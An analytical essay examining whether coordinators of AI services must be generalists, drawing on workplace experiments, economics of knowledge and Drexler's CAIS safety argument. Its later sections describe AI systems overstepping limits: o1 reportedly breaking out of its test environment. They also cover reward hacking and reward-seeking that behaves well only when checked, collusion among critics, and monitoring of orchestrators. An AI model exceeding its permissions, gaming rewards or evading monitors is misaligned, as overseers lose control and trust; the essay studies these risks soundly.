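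Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6.3% higher, individuals with AI 9.6% higher, and pairs with AI 10.2% higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people with complementary expertise without it. Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketing ones. With AI, the graders' ratings of how technical the ideas were no longer differed by profession.

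AI also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Without AI, two of them working together did little better than one working alone. With AI, one working alone could match a pair that included someone who did this work regularly.

However, the employees may not have understood the other profession any better. The AI wrote most of the sentences in many of the submitted proposals, and more than three quarters in some. The ideas may have become more balanced because GPT-4 was trained on text about both chemistry and marketing, not because the employees had absorbed either. Keeping so much of the AI's text doesn't prove that the employees were passive, since they could have guided the AI through many drafts.

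Using AI may also have made the employees worse at judging ideas. Everyone had to produce five initial ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users' final proposals were still better on average because their initial ideas were better. The researchers suggest that the AI may have been too agreeable, or that people judge an idea less critically when they haven't worked it out themselves.

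### Why the gap closed in one company and not the other

The Procter and Gamble employees worked on problems much closer to what they already knew than IG's software developers did. They all knew the company, and the problems came from their own business units, so a chemist there probably understood a good deal about selling toothpaste. IG's marketing specialists, who also caught up with the experts, were in a similar position. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect that a chemist could catch up with the experts on a tax dispute.

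The tasks also differed. Employees at Procter and Gamble only had to produce a proposal, which is closer to planning the IG article than to writing it. A plan can be fairly general, and a newcomer can often tell whether the AI's suggestion makes sense. Writing the article took many small choices about tone and emphasis, which people usually learn to make through experience. The Kenyan owners had to put the advice into practice with their own money. Differences in how the studies measured success may also have exaggerated the gap between their results, since the Kenyan trial measured profits and nobody reported whether the Procter and Gamble ideas sold.

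The AI's own knowledge may matter even more. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, compares earlier experiments and suggests that AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies the expertise they lack or is reliably good at the task. It tends to widen those gaps, or do harm, when users have to decide what to accept. For example, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support workers helped novices most. In another study the paper cites, inexperienced online sales staff gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced staff. But on a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it reached the right answer less often than those who worked without it.

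*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports broadly consistent results from a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. When the best workers used the AI, they took longer to respond, and their customers more often contacted the company again immediately. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on how well the tool fits a worker's established routine. The best workers presumably had little missing knowledge for the AI to supply, so the interruption may have hurt their work more than the suggestions helped.

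*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involves tasks that belong to another occupation. These users, like the participants at IG and Procter and Gamble, work with a generalist AI. GPT-4 could suggest both the chemistry and the advertising, so the user didn't have to connect them. Drexler's narrower services can't do that, so the connection has to come from somewhere else. The Procter and Gamble result therefore suggests that a user can do without breadth when the AI has it, which doesn't refute step 4.

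### Learning from explanations

An AI that explains its work might give the user the missing background. A city engineer who has read fifty explanations of why trusses fail will probably understand the next inspection report better. On this view, a lack of absorptive capacity is an obstacle only at the beginning. Candelon and Bojinov think AI can greatly shorten the time people need to learn neighbouring tasks. Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, was more doubtful about distant ones, and told Harvard Business Review that AI speeds up expertise only for people "already in the neighborhood of that domain".

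Doing better work with AI doesn't show that the user has learned anything. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on this question, distinguishes assisted performance from competence that people keep. One study it covers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found a possibly precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was not randomized, and the AI marked growths on a screen without explaining anything, so it is limited evidence about an AI that teaches.

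In a more relevant experiment, which *Verified, not generated* recounts, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. An AI can therefore be designed to protect learning, but an employee with an article due in an hour will probably prefer the answer. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about brief exposure also applies, since someone who reads one explanation per project may never practise enough to remember it.

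An AI orchestrator has less trouble remembering, because it can save an explanation and put it in its prompt the next time a truss comes up. It also doesn't need to understand a field in general if the explanation contains the one fact that matters now, such as the number of trucks assumed in the simulation.

The simulation may make hundreds of assumptions, about joints, temperature, the grade of the steel and much else, and it has to select which ones to mention. Listing all of them would leave the orchestrator with the same problem as reading the source. Listing only a few requires guessing what the orchestrator doesn't know and what the other services have found. The orchestrator could help by asking which assumptions would change the answer most, which takes no engineering knowledge. A program that accepts measurements and returns a load factor can't answer that question unless its developer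 anticipated it. A service that can discuss its assumptions with a client from another field usually contains a language model, so it can probably do much more than its job requires.

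## Coordinating services without a generalist

Step 4 assumes that one orchestrator must have the knowledge needed to connect the services. People often coordinate their work without anyone who has such knowledge. Nobody knows how to do everything that goes into building an aircraft, from mining the ore to certifying the engines, yet aircraft get built. AI services could copy several of the arrangements that make this possible. Each one reduces what the coordinator needs to know, though other parts of the system must still have most of that knowledge.

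### Following a procedure

In the simplest arrangement, somebody who understands the whole job divides it once, and workers who don't understand it follow the instructions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models asked in 2025 for the complete list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

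MAKER uses a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each call receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. A standard strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The call returns a move and the new positions, and the program passes these to the next call.

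Several calls answer each step, and the program accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and the wrong calls all give the same wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right one is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the system would make about 1,049 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance of making no mistakes, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

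Voting works only if the calls don't all make the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds. The program also discarded badly formatted answers and unusually long ones, because long, rambling answers often contained confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

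The steps also have to be small. If each worker had to make 1,000 moves at once, with the same error rate per move, only 37% of its answers would be entirely right. Two workers would then rarely agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost of reaching a decision grows exponentially with the number of moves per worker.

None of the workers has to plan anything. Meyerson and colleagues, who built MAKER, supplied the strategy, the size of a step and the format in which one call passes its result to the next. They did this to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can think of one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle.

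The puzzle also makes handing over easy, because the next worker needs only the positions of the disks and the last move. A bridge can't be described so completely. If the inspection report omits the grade of steel, a thousand calls to the simulation service could all use the same wrong grade, and a unanimous vote would not reveal the error.

Showing a worker only its own step can also do harm. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow written procedures in simulated customer conversations. In one arrangement, a program built with the LangGraph toolkit tracked the current step and gave the model only that step's instructions. Wherever the procedure branched, the program made an extra call to the model to choose the branch. In the other, the model received the whole procedure at the start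 and tracked its own place in it. Each arrangement handled 200 conversations per procedure.

| Procedure | Number of steps | Failures, one step at a time (%) | Failures, whole procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24.0 | 11.5 |
| Technical support for Zoom | 14 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

A conversation counted as a failure if it scored three or less out of five for completing the procedure. Claude Sonnet scored the conversations on this and on accuracy, consistency, handling of surprises and naturalness. The model with the whole procedure scored higher on all five criteria for all three procedures. Because a Claude model might give higher scores to Claude's unconstrained writing, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations. Its scores were significantly higher for the whole procedure in 11 of the 15 comparisons and for the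 step-by-step program in none, though the difference in naturalness nearly disappeared. Using the whole procedure took fewer calls but cost 30–40% more, because every call included the full text.

Dennis and colleagues think that a model loses track of the conversation when it sees one step at a time. That is plausible, but one of their examples is weak evidence for it. The step-by-step agent treats a travel budget of €2,600 as the total for four friends, although the customer means €2,600 each, and they blame the program for losing this information. In the excerpt, however, the simulated customer has just described the budget as "€2600 total for 4 people".

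The result doesn't contradict MAKER's. In the puzzle, a worker gains nothing from looking ahead, while in an insurance claim, knowing what the company must decide later helps the agent ask the right questions now. The claims procedure was also quite short, at about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A coordinator that can read such a text when needed may not have to know much about insurance beforehand. But Claude Sonnet is a generalist and surely knew a good deal about insurance already, so the experiment doesn't show how well a narrower model would use the same text.

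It also provides little evidence about Drexler's services. Dennis and colleagues used one model throughout and excluded jobs whose steps need different models. They think an external program may still be useful for those jobs, for smaller models, and for jobs that involve outside tools or databases. Their customers and procedures were synthetic, and they tested only one toolkit.

In either arrangement, someone has to write the procedure. A comprehensive set of services would need one for every kind of job, and the knowledge that step 4 assigns to the orchestrator would be spread among thousands of authors.

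### Prices

In a market economy, nobody writes the procedure. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists "solely as the dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people have, and that no single mind could collect it. He thought prices let people coordinate anyway. In his example, if somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises and everyone else uses less of it. They have to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why.

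Drexler proposed running software this way three decades before he described CAIS. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) imagined programs that charge one another for services and pay computer owners for memory and processing time. To be useful to the rest of the system, a program would only have to sell its results for more than it paid for its inputs.

For example, a program that has calculated something can store the result or calculate it again whenever a client asks. Suppose it gets five requests an hour and each calculation costs 2 cents. Storing the result is then worth up to 10 cents an hour. If demand from other programs raises the price of that memory to 12 cents an hour, the program deletes the result. That frees the memory for a more valuable use, even though no component has information about both uses.

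Traders in such a market need little intelligence. Miller and Drexler cited laboratory auctions in which people could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens, without knowing what the other traders wanted. Prices still moved quickly to the level that is optimal in economic theory. Programs with simple bidding rules did about as well. Programs that needed more sophistication could hire other programs to negotiate for them.

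However, a price is a much better guide to how scarce something is than to whether it suits the buyer's purpose. A manufacturer who responds to the price of tin already knows what tin is and can tell whether a delivery contains it. Miller and Drexler distinguished a program's competence (what it can do) from its performance (the time and resources it uses), and they expected prices to help mainly with performance. One of their most detailed examples is a lookup table, which finds the entry for a given key. Every correct version returns the same entry, so the buyer can choose by speed and cost. But two structural simulations may give different answers about the same bridge, and one may be cheaper because it ignores fatigue.

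Miller and Drexler proposed a market in reputations to deal with quality. A rating service would buy from sellers anonymously, as a restaurant critic does, and sell its findings. A new program without a reputation could deposit money that it would forfeit if its work was bad. But they expected rating services to work when somebody can judge the quality of a purchase, and the deposit needs a third party who can judge it too. Neither helps much with a load calculation, which is close to a credence good.

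They also saw that a program might need advice on which helper to hire, and then advice on which adviser to use. They proposed giving each program a fixed chooser at the start and letting competition eliminate the programs that chose badly. The buyer then doesn't have to understand its suppliers, but this works only if bad choices lead to failures that somebody notices and can tolerate, which makes it better suited to lookup tables than to bridges.

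Prices wouldn't reveal the mismatch over trucks either. The city could pay fair prices for both an accurate traffic forecast and an accurate simulation that assumes different traffic. A contract could make the owner of the simulation service pay for any strengthening the bridge later needs, which would give the owner a reason to ask about future trucks. But the owner would have to understand enough about traffic to ask, so the need for that knowledge would move from the orchestrator to the owner.

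Miller and Drexler predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Advertising, bargaining and keeping accounts all use resources, which is why firms don't use markets for everything they do internally. A centrally directed group of services that handled only bridges would still need a coordinator with some knowledge of bridges. But no coordinator would need a broad view of the whole market, as long as each group could judge what the others sell.

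### Specialists who overlap

A market leaves it to chance whether sellers know anything about one another's work. The psychologist Donald Campbell wanted academic specialties to overlap by design. CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism* quotes his 1969 complaint that universities produce "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps". Jacobs (2021), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, describes Campbell's two-part diagram of the problem and his ideal. One half shows disciplines as tight clusters of specialties with empty space between them. The other shows specialties spread evenly and overlapping like fish scales.

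In Campbell's "fish-scale model of omniscience", scholars cover all knowledge collectively, without each one having to study everything. Hodgson (2022) writes in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* that Campbell favoured focused specialties that cross the boundaries between disciplines. *Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* applies the idea to research teams, in which people from distant fields don't have to work together directly because colleagues in intermediate fields can connect them.

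In the bridge example, the inspection service would have some knowledge of simulations, the simulation service some knowledge of traffic, and the traffic service some knowledge of how long repairs close a road. Two services would then have knowledge relevant to the mismatch over trucks, and either might catch it. This arrangement provides the partial overlap that Cohen and Levinthal recommended, and it doesn't require a generalist. The system needs more knowledge in total because neighbouring services must share some of it, but each service needs only a little beyond its own field.

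Linking each service only to a few similar ones greatly reduces the number of overlaps needed, but information can be lost on its way between distant services. Suppose 1,024 services form a square grid with 32 on each side, and each overlaps only with the ones directly beside, above and below it. There are 523,776 pairs of services but only 1,984 overlaps, so most pairs need nothing in common. But information from one corner has to pass through 62 handovers to reach the opposite corner. If each handover preserves an important detail 99% of the time, the detail arrives intact only 54% of the time. Most jobs would presumably involve services that are much closer together, but a system built this way would be worst at jobs that combine distant fields.

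Somebody also has to decide which fields are neighbours. Road salt corrodes steel, so a service that plans winter road maintenance may have records that the inspection service needs. A designer who arranged services by academic subject would probably put these two far apart. A question can also involve fields that nobody had thought of as related. A generalist might make the connection, while overlapping specialists can make it only if the right overlap already exists or they can form a new one.

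Campbell proposed his model as a way to organize science, and he complained that real universities don't follow it. A set of AI services might not follow it either, because developers may crowd into the most profitable fields and leave gaps between them. The missing foundations service in the bridge example is such a gap, and someone has to notice it before it can be filled.

### Passing hard problems upward

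In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano described another way to economize on knowledge. In his model, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialized problem solvers. Nobody has to decide in advance who should get which problem, because a worker tries each one first and asks for help if necessary.

One helper can support many workers. Suppose each worker gets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and each referral takes a tenth of the helper's day. A worker then makes 0.2 referrals a day on average, which take up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the helper's time, so one helper can serve 50 workers. In general the number is:

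1 / ((1 − q)h)

Here q is the share of problems the workers solve themselves, and h is the share of a helper's day that each referral takes. If the workers learned to solve 90%, the helper could serve 100 of them. If the helper can solve three quarters of the problems it receives, the original group solves 95% of its problems, although 50 of its 51 members can solve only 80%.

The evidence comes largely from law firms, where partners handle the difficult questions and associates handle the routine ones. Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* estimates that this division of work raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. The estimate depends on their model of how lawyers would otherwise have worked, since they couldn't observe the same lawyers working without firms.

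In this simple version, the helper's knowledge is rarer than the workers' but no broader. If all 50 workers inspect bridges, their helper has to know about unusual bridges but doesn't need to know tax law. If the 50 workers are in 50 different fields, a single helper has to know about the unusual cases in all 50, which is more than step 4 requires of an orchestrator. If each field had its own helper instead, each helper would serve only one worker and be idle 98% of the time. That would be very expensive for a firm that pays its helpers a salary, so it might prefer one person who can cover several fields.

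This cost falls as the market grows. *Managerial Leverage is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, by Garicano and Hubbard, uses data on thousands of law offices to test a model in which each person's knowledge becomes narrower as the market grows. A lawyer in a small town may have to handle divorces, wills and land sales, while one in a big city can specialize in divorces. An AI service can have clients all over the world, and an idle one costs little, so the economic reason for having helpers with broad knowledge is weaker for AI than for people.

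Referral narrows the workers' knowledge too. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, from *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, less skilled people learn less when they can ask others for directions than when they work alone, and the helpers hold the knowledge that the less skilled no longer learn.

However, workers still have to recognize what they can't do. Suppose the workers in the example refer only half of the problems they can't solve and give wrong answers to the rest. The helper gets half as many referrals and could serve 100 workers, so the system looks more efficient, but one answer in ten is wrong. This is a serious risk with language models, which are poor at predicting their own performance.

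Referral also works best when each problem reaches at least one worker who finds it hard. The mismatch over trucks causes no difficulty for either the traffic service or the simulation service, so neither would refer it to a helper. Somebody would first have to assign a worker to check for such mismatches.

### Dividing the problem again and again

The last way to avoid needing a generalist would be to have the same kind of limited worker that carries out a task also divide it. AI safety researchers call this factored cognition. A worker that receives a question too large to answer directly splits it into smaller questions. Other workers split those again until each piece is small enough for one worker to answer, and the answers are then passed back up and combined. No worker has to understand the whole problem, and the one at the top is no more capable than the others.

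Meyerson and colleagues tried a general version of MAKER on the multiplication of large numbers, which language models find difficult. One group of workers proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. For example, 347 × 26 can be split into 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, which add up to 9,022. A second group votes on the proposed splits, a third solves the smallest problems, and a fourth votes on the solutions. Meyerson and colleagues described the results as promising but preliminary.

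Multiplication is a favourable case because schools teach people how to split it, and the method appears many times in a language model's training data. The pieces are also smaller versions of the original problem, so the workers at every level need the same knowledge. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems are impossible or impractical to divide this way.

Voting on how to divide a question is also riskier than voting on a move in a puzzle. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If most workers forget the foundations when they divide the council's question about the bridge, the vote will select a division that omits them, and adding voters will make that outcome more certain. The final answer could then leave out the foundations even if every later step is done perfectly.

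How the workers are limited also matters. In MAKER, each worker is given very little of the task, but the model behind it was trained on text about nearly everything. Factored cognition with such workers replaces one generalist that handles the whole problem with many generalists that each handle a small part. If each worker covered only one field, the worker at the top would have to divide a question about subjects outside its field. It could start with a question that requires no engineering knowledge, such as what usually causes old bridges to collapse, but that question would still have to reach a worker that covers rivers.

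## What a generalist coordinator does to the safety argument

Suppose the city gives the bridge job to one orchestrator that knows a fair amount about steel, rivers, traffic and contracts, and just as much about medicine and tax. According to step 5 of the argument, the city has given up what made separate services safe, and according to step 6, the case for separate services is weaker. Whether that is right depends on why Drexler thought services were safe.

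### Why Drexler thought services were safer

One reason is that services have bounded tasks. A system with an unlimited goal, such as making as much money as possible, has a use for more resources, influence and its own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence. A service that must return a traffic forecast by Friday has little use for these things. Drexler thought that training for efficiency would tighten the limits further, since a service that uses computing time on anything except its task will do worse.

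Drexler's model also separates development from use. Developers train and test a service, then release a version that stays the same until they replace it, so the version in use is the one they tested. The AGI that worried other writers, by contrast, learns as it acts and rewrites itself.

Developers can also restrict a service's knowledge and resources. Drexler pointed out that a component can't pass on information it never had, however it communicates. He also expected the pattern of calls between services to be informative. A system that organizes food production has good reasons to call services for cooking and delivery, but if it called one that makes neurotoxins, a monitor could flag the call.

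Finally, services can compete and check one another. Some writers feared that very capable systems would cooperate to deceive people. Drexler replied that such collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different training, information and roles, and any one of them can expose the others. For example, if each of five independent critics has an even chance of exposing a false report, all five miss it only about 3% of the time. He also favoured critics that don't remember earlier cases, because they have less opportunity to settle into cooperating.

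Drexler warned that services could still help people build dangerous agents, and that interconnected services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Only one of these protections, the restriction on knowledge, requires a component to be narrow. A component that knows about everything can still have a bounded task, a fixed version and competitors. Drexler made this point in his section on translation. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself, even for jobs as large as planning a city's transport, but worried about the same knowledge in an autonomous company that pursued profit without limit. He also thought breadth could help with safety, because a model that had learned from law, history, fiction and advice columns could predict which plans people would object to.

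Another section of Drexler's report is titled "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems", but its text doesn't clearly endorse generalist coordinators. Its examples include modern corporations and a translation program in which a managing component sends pieces of a sentence to a few of the program's thousands of small expert networks. In both, the whole system is broadly capable, but the coordinating part may not be. The report's section on translation is therefore better evidence that Drexler would have accepted a broad component.

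So step 5 is mostly wrong as an account of Drexler's argument, but step 6 is right to the extent that breadth removes some protection. A generalist might be able to plan a fraud, which an orchestrator that knows only about bridges probably couldn't do. A generalist's calls are also harder to monitor. If it handles every kind of question, a call to a toxicology service isn't suspicious in itself, since the city might want to know about lead in the old paint. A monitor would have to compare each call with the client's request and judge whether it made sense, which takes some understanding of the subject.

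### Whether coordination can stay bounded

The larger disagreement is about whether a coordinator's task can be bounded at all. Ngo accepted that many services could have bounded tasks, but doubted that an overseer allocating the other services could. To learn to carry out and monitor complicated plans, the overseer would probably need training on very long tasks, and that training might give it lasting goals.

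Ngo also doubted that many tasks can be split up. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, and couldn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would share that impression. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If services turn out to need the same abilities, building one system that has them all may be cheaper.

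Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes a similar point about cost with an invented example. If building an AI from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks cost only about $2 trillion. Barnett still expected specialized systems, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But some jobs, such as a chief executive's, might benefit so much from generality that nobody would want to trim the model. An orchestrator's job is quite like a chief executive's, so the same might be true of it.

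Most services would then derive from a few general models and could inherit the same faults. Barnett thought this might be roughly offset because a few large developers are easier to control than many small ones. Shared faults would still be a problem for Drexler's AI critics. If all five have the same blind spot, they could miss a false report half the time, instead of the 3% expected if they erred independently. Drexler later suggested that developers could make these models differ through further training or different prompts. Prompts alone may not be enough, since the agents in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' study shared many failures despite having different instructions.

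Drexler also needed people to choose services over general agents. He argued that they would have no compelling reason not to, because buyers want a bridge assessed or a patient treated, and a development service can supply any ability that is missing. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect the opposite. (A tool AI only gives answers and leaves people to act on them.)

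The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose the services take nine days to assess a bridge and an engineer takes one day to approve the result. Removing the engineer saves a tenth of the time. If the services become ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 days, and removing the engineer saves more than half of it. As the services get faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time. One reader of Ngo's comments thought people could keep control anyway, just as a driver follows Google Maps but won't turn onto a closed road. Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the example of drivers, arguing that people who always follow the directions lose the ability to correct them.

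Ngo expected that the same pressure would lead to companies run by AI systems with goals such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

Branwen's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent. An agent can do whatever a tool does by answering and taking no further action. It can also choose which data to learn from, where to look next and when to stop, and it will sometimes do better for it. The Conductor's modest gains from replanning give this some support. But choosing the next step of a job is very different from having goals that outlast the job. Drexler classed agents with bounded tasks as services, so this argument doesn't count against him unless choosing steps leads to having lasting goals.

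*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is little evidence of lasting goals, because the model was trying to finish its assigned task. But it does show a weakness in Drexler's case, because a system may exceed its permissions to complete even a bounded task.

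### Drexler's later view

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report and found that language models fitted much of it, since one general model can translate, summarize or write code depending on how people adapt it. He wrote that general capabilities can support focused roles. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and that language models had significantly weakened his claim that a single general system would be too complicated. He also found it "far from reassuring" that a language model, which can imitate almost any character, could readily act out the behaviour that safety researchers fear most, whatever goals would be rational for it.

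By 2025 Drexler expected the coordinator to be a generalist, and he wrote in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". He thought specialists would do most of the detailed work, partly because large models take so much computing power to train. A larger model needs more computation for each piece of text and also needs more text to learn from, so the computing power required grows roughly with the square of its size. The computing power that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion.

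This comes close to accepting step 4, but Drexler qualified it in a note. He wrote that an orchestrator needs to know what to ask for, but doesn't need encyclopedic knowledge. Developers could therefore filter its training data and let it consult outside sources selectively, which would restore some of the protection that breadth removes. He reported no test of how much knowledge developers can remove before the orchestrator stops asking good questions. The bridge example suggests it might not be much, because an orchestrator that had never come across erosion around bridge piers wouldn't know to look it up.

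Drexler warned in the same essay that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own, and this matters more for step 5. An orchestrator that knows little but has a large budget and access to every service might do more harm than a knowledgeable one that can only write reports. If so, keeping the coordinator narrow would be a poor way to keep it safe.

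Drexler's more recent answer is to organize AI systems the way large institutions organize people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes competing systems that propose plans, people who choose between them with AI advice, specialized systems that carry out bounded parts of the plan within set budgets, and others that monitor the results. Nobody who works on a Moon landing understands all of it, and no single agent controls it. He thinks a structure like this can be trustworthy even if some components aren't, because no component is critical. But a single orchestrator is a critical component if it chooses the services, sets their tasks and decides which critics see the results, however much or little it knows.

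### Knowledge, authority, memory and goals

The word "general" tends to combine four properties, and separating them makes the debate clearer. The first is what a system knows. The second is its authority, meaning what it may decide, spend or change. The third is its memory, which can last for one job or carry over to the next. The fourth is its goals, which can end with the job or continue after it.

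| | What the bridge job needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How trusses and parallel beams fail | How to treat an infection |
| Authority | To order inspections and simulations within a budget | To sign contracts or close the road |
| Memory | The results so far, and each service's record | Private notes that carry over to later jobs |
| Goals | A sound recommendation by an agreed date | To keep the city as a client |

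If the same orchestrator also has to advise a hospital, it needs to know something about infections, so the first row has to change. But advising the hospital doesn't require it to sign contracts, keep private notes or want the city's business. The six-step argument shows at most that a coordinator needs broad knowledge, and doesn't address the other three properties.

An orchestrator plans better with a record of earlier steps and chooses services better with records of past jobs. These records can be kept outside the orchestrator, so using them need not conflict with Drexler's preference for systems without memory. The simplest routers look up past results in a stored list that people can read and correct, and an orchestrator could do the same.

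The orchestrator can also do long-term work without long-range goals. If the city wants someone to look after the bridge for fifty years, it can order a new assessment every year. Each assessment ends with a report, and a fresh copy of the orchestrator starts the next one from the file, so no copy needs a goal that outlasts its own assessment. However, if each copy can leave instructions for the next, the series could start to pursue something nobody asked for, which is the kind of unplanned behaviour Drexler warned about. To catch this, somebody would have to read the file as well as the reports.

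Authority is the hardest to limit, because a coordinator has to direct other services to be useful, and this gives it, to some extent, the power to do whatever they can do on request. Airbnb's customer support system shows what a developer can do about this. It replaced an older version in which one model with 235 billion parameters decided what a customer needed, chose an action such as a cancellation and wrote the reply (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*).

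The new version's orchestrator is a model of the same size and type as before, but it can only make structured tool calls. It can, for example, look up a policy, select a reservation, offer a listed action or pass the customer to a person. It can make at most three rounds of calls before the customer must get a reply. A smaller model then writes the reply from the material the orchestrator gathered, and can't choose a new action, look anything up or call in a person. Ordinary software checks the result and blocks any action the orchestrator didn't select.

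In replays of the same customer messages, for every 100 reservations that customers needed to see, the old version showed about 75, along with roughly 830 wrong ones. The new version showed about 67, along with 8 wrong ones. Replies that offered a nonexistent action fell from 2.14% to zero. The software would have blocked any such reply, so the zero shows that the barrier works, but the models may still be making the mistake.

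The new version had drawbacks. The score for style and tone fell from 76.2 to 68.5. Zhao and colleagues also examined 6,945 messages for which the old version had shown a reservation or listing and the new one had selected none. The new version answered slightly less than half of them correctly.

The orchestrator presumably knows as much as the old model did, but it can do much less. It is a good example of broad competence with narrow authority, though a fairly easy one, because Airbnb's customers mostly want the same few things and its designers could list the permitted actions in advance. A comprehensive set of services, by contrast, includes one that develops new services, so a coordinator allowed to call all of them could create abilities that aren't on any list. Restricting a model to listed actions also doesn't prevent harm from those actions, such as cancelling the wrong reservation.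 The replays didn't test whether the restrictions would hold against a model trying to get around them.

### When the breadth is in the workers

Restricting the orchestrator does less for safety if its workers are generalists. ToolOrchestra's small orchestrator, for example, relied mostly on broad models such as GPT-5. Filtering an orchestrator's training data wouldn't achieve much if the orchestrator could ask a worker like that for a plan to commit fraud. The worker would have to refuse, or a monitor would have to catch the request. Each worker's authority also matters, because a broad worker that can only return text to the orchestrator is less risky than one that can also spend money or send messages.

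Narrow workers aren't necessarily safe either. Another reply to Ngo's comments argued that dangerous services can often be narrow technical problem solvers, whereas services that protect people tend to need general reasoning. For example, a program that designs toxic molecules needs to know only chemistry, but recognizing when a customer who claims to make pesticides is probably lying takes knowledge of chemistry, business and people. If that is right, a rule against broad components would remove more of the protective services than of the dangerous ones.

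Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers the possibility that general capability first appears in a group of coordinated agents, none of which is general alone. Safety tests usually examine one model at a time, so every agent could pass while the group could do things that no test had covered. The paper proposes confining such groups to controlled markets, where people can audit transactions, agents have reputations to lose, and connections to the outside economy are limited.

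Drexler would agree that the system as a whole is general. But he presented the division into services mainly as a source of safety, while the DeepMind paper treats coordination between agents as a source of risk that needs its own protections. On that view, checking that no component has broad abilities would do little to show that the system is safe. Like Miller and Drexler's market, the paper's proposal relies on reputations, which are a poor guide to the quality of credence goods.

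### Training on many kinds of job

Developers would presumably train a generalist orchestrator on many kinds of job, and that variety might encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn the reward and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. For example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might refuse to rig a test only because it expects a grader to notice. Reward-seeking would be hard to detect in an orchestrator, because the orchestrator would behave well whenever it expected somebody to check.

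Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposed much the same from a simplified model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

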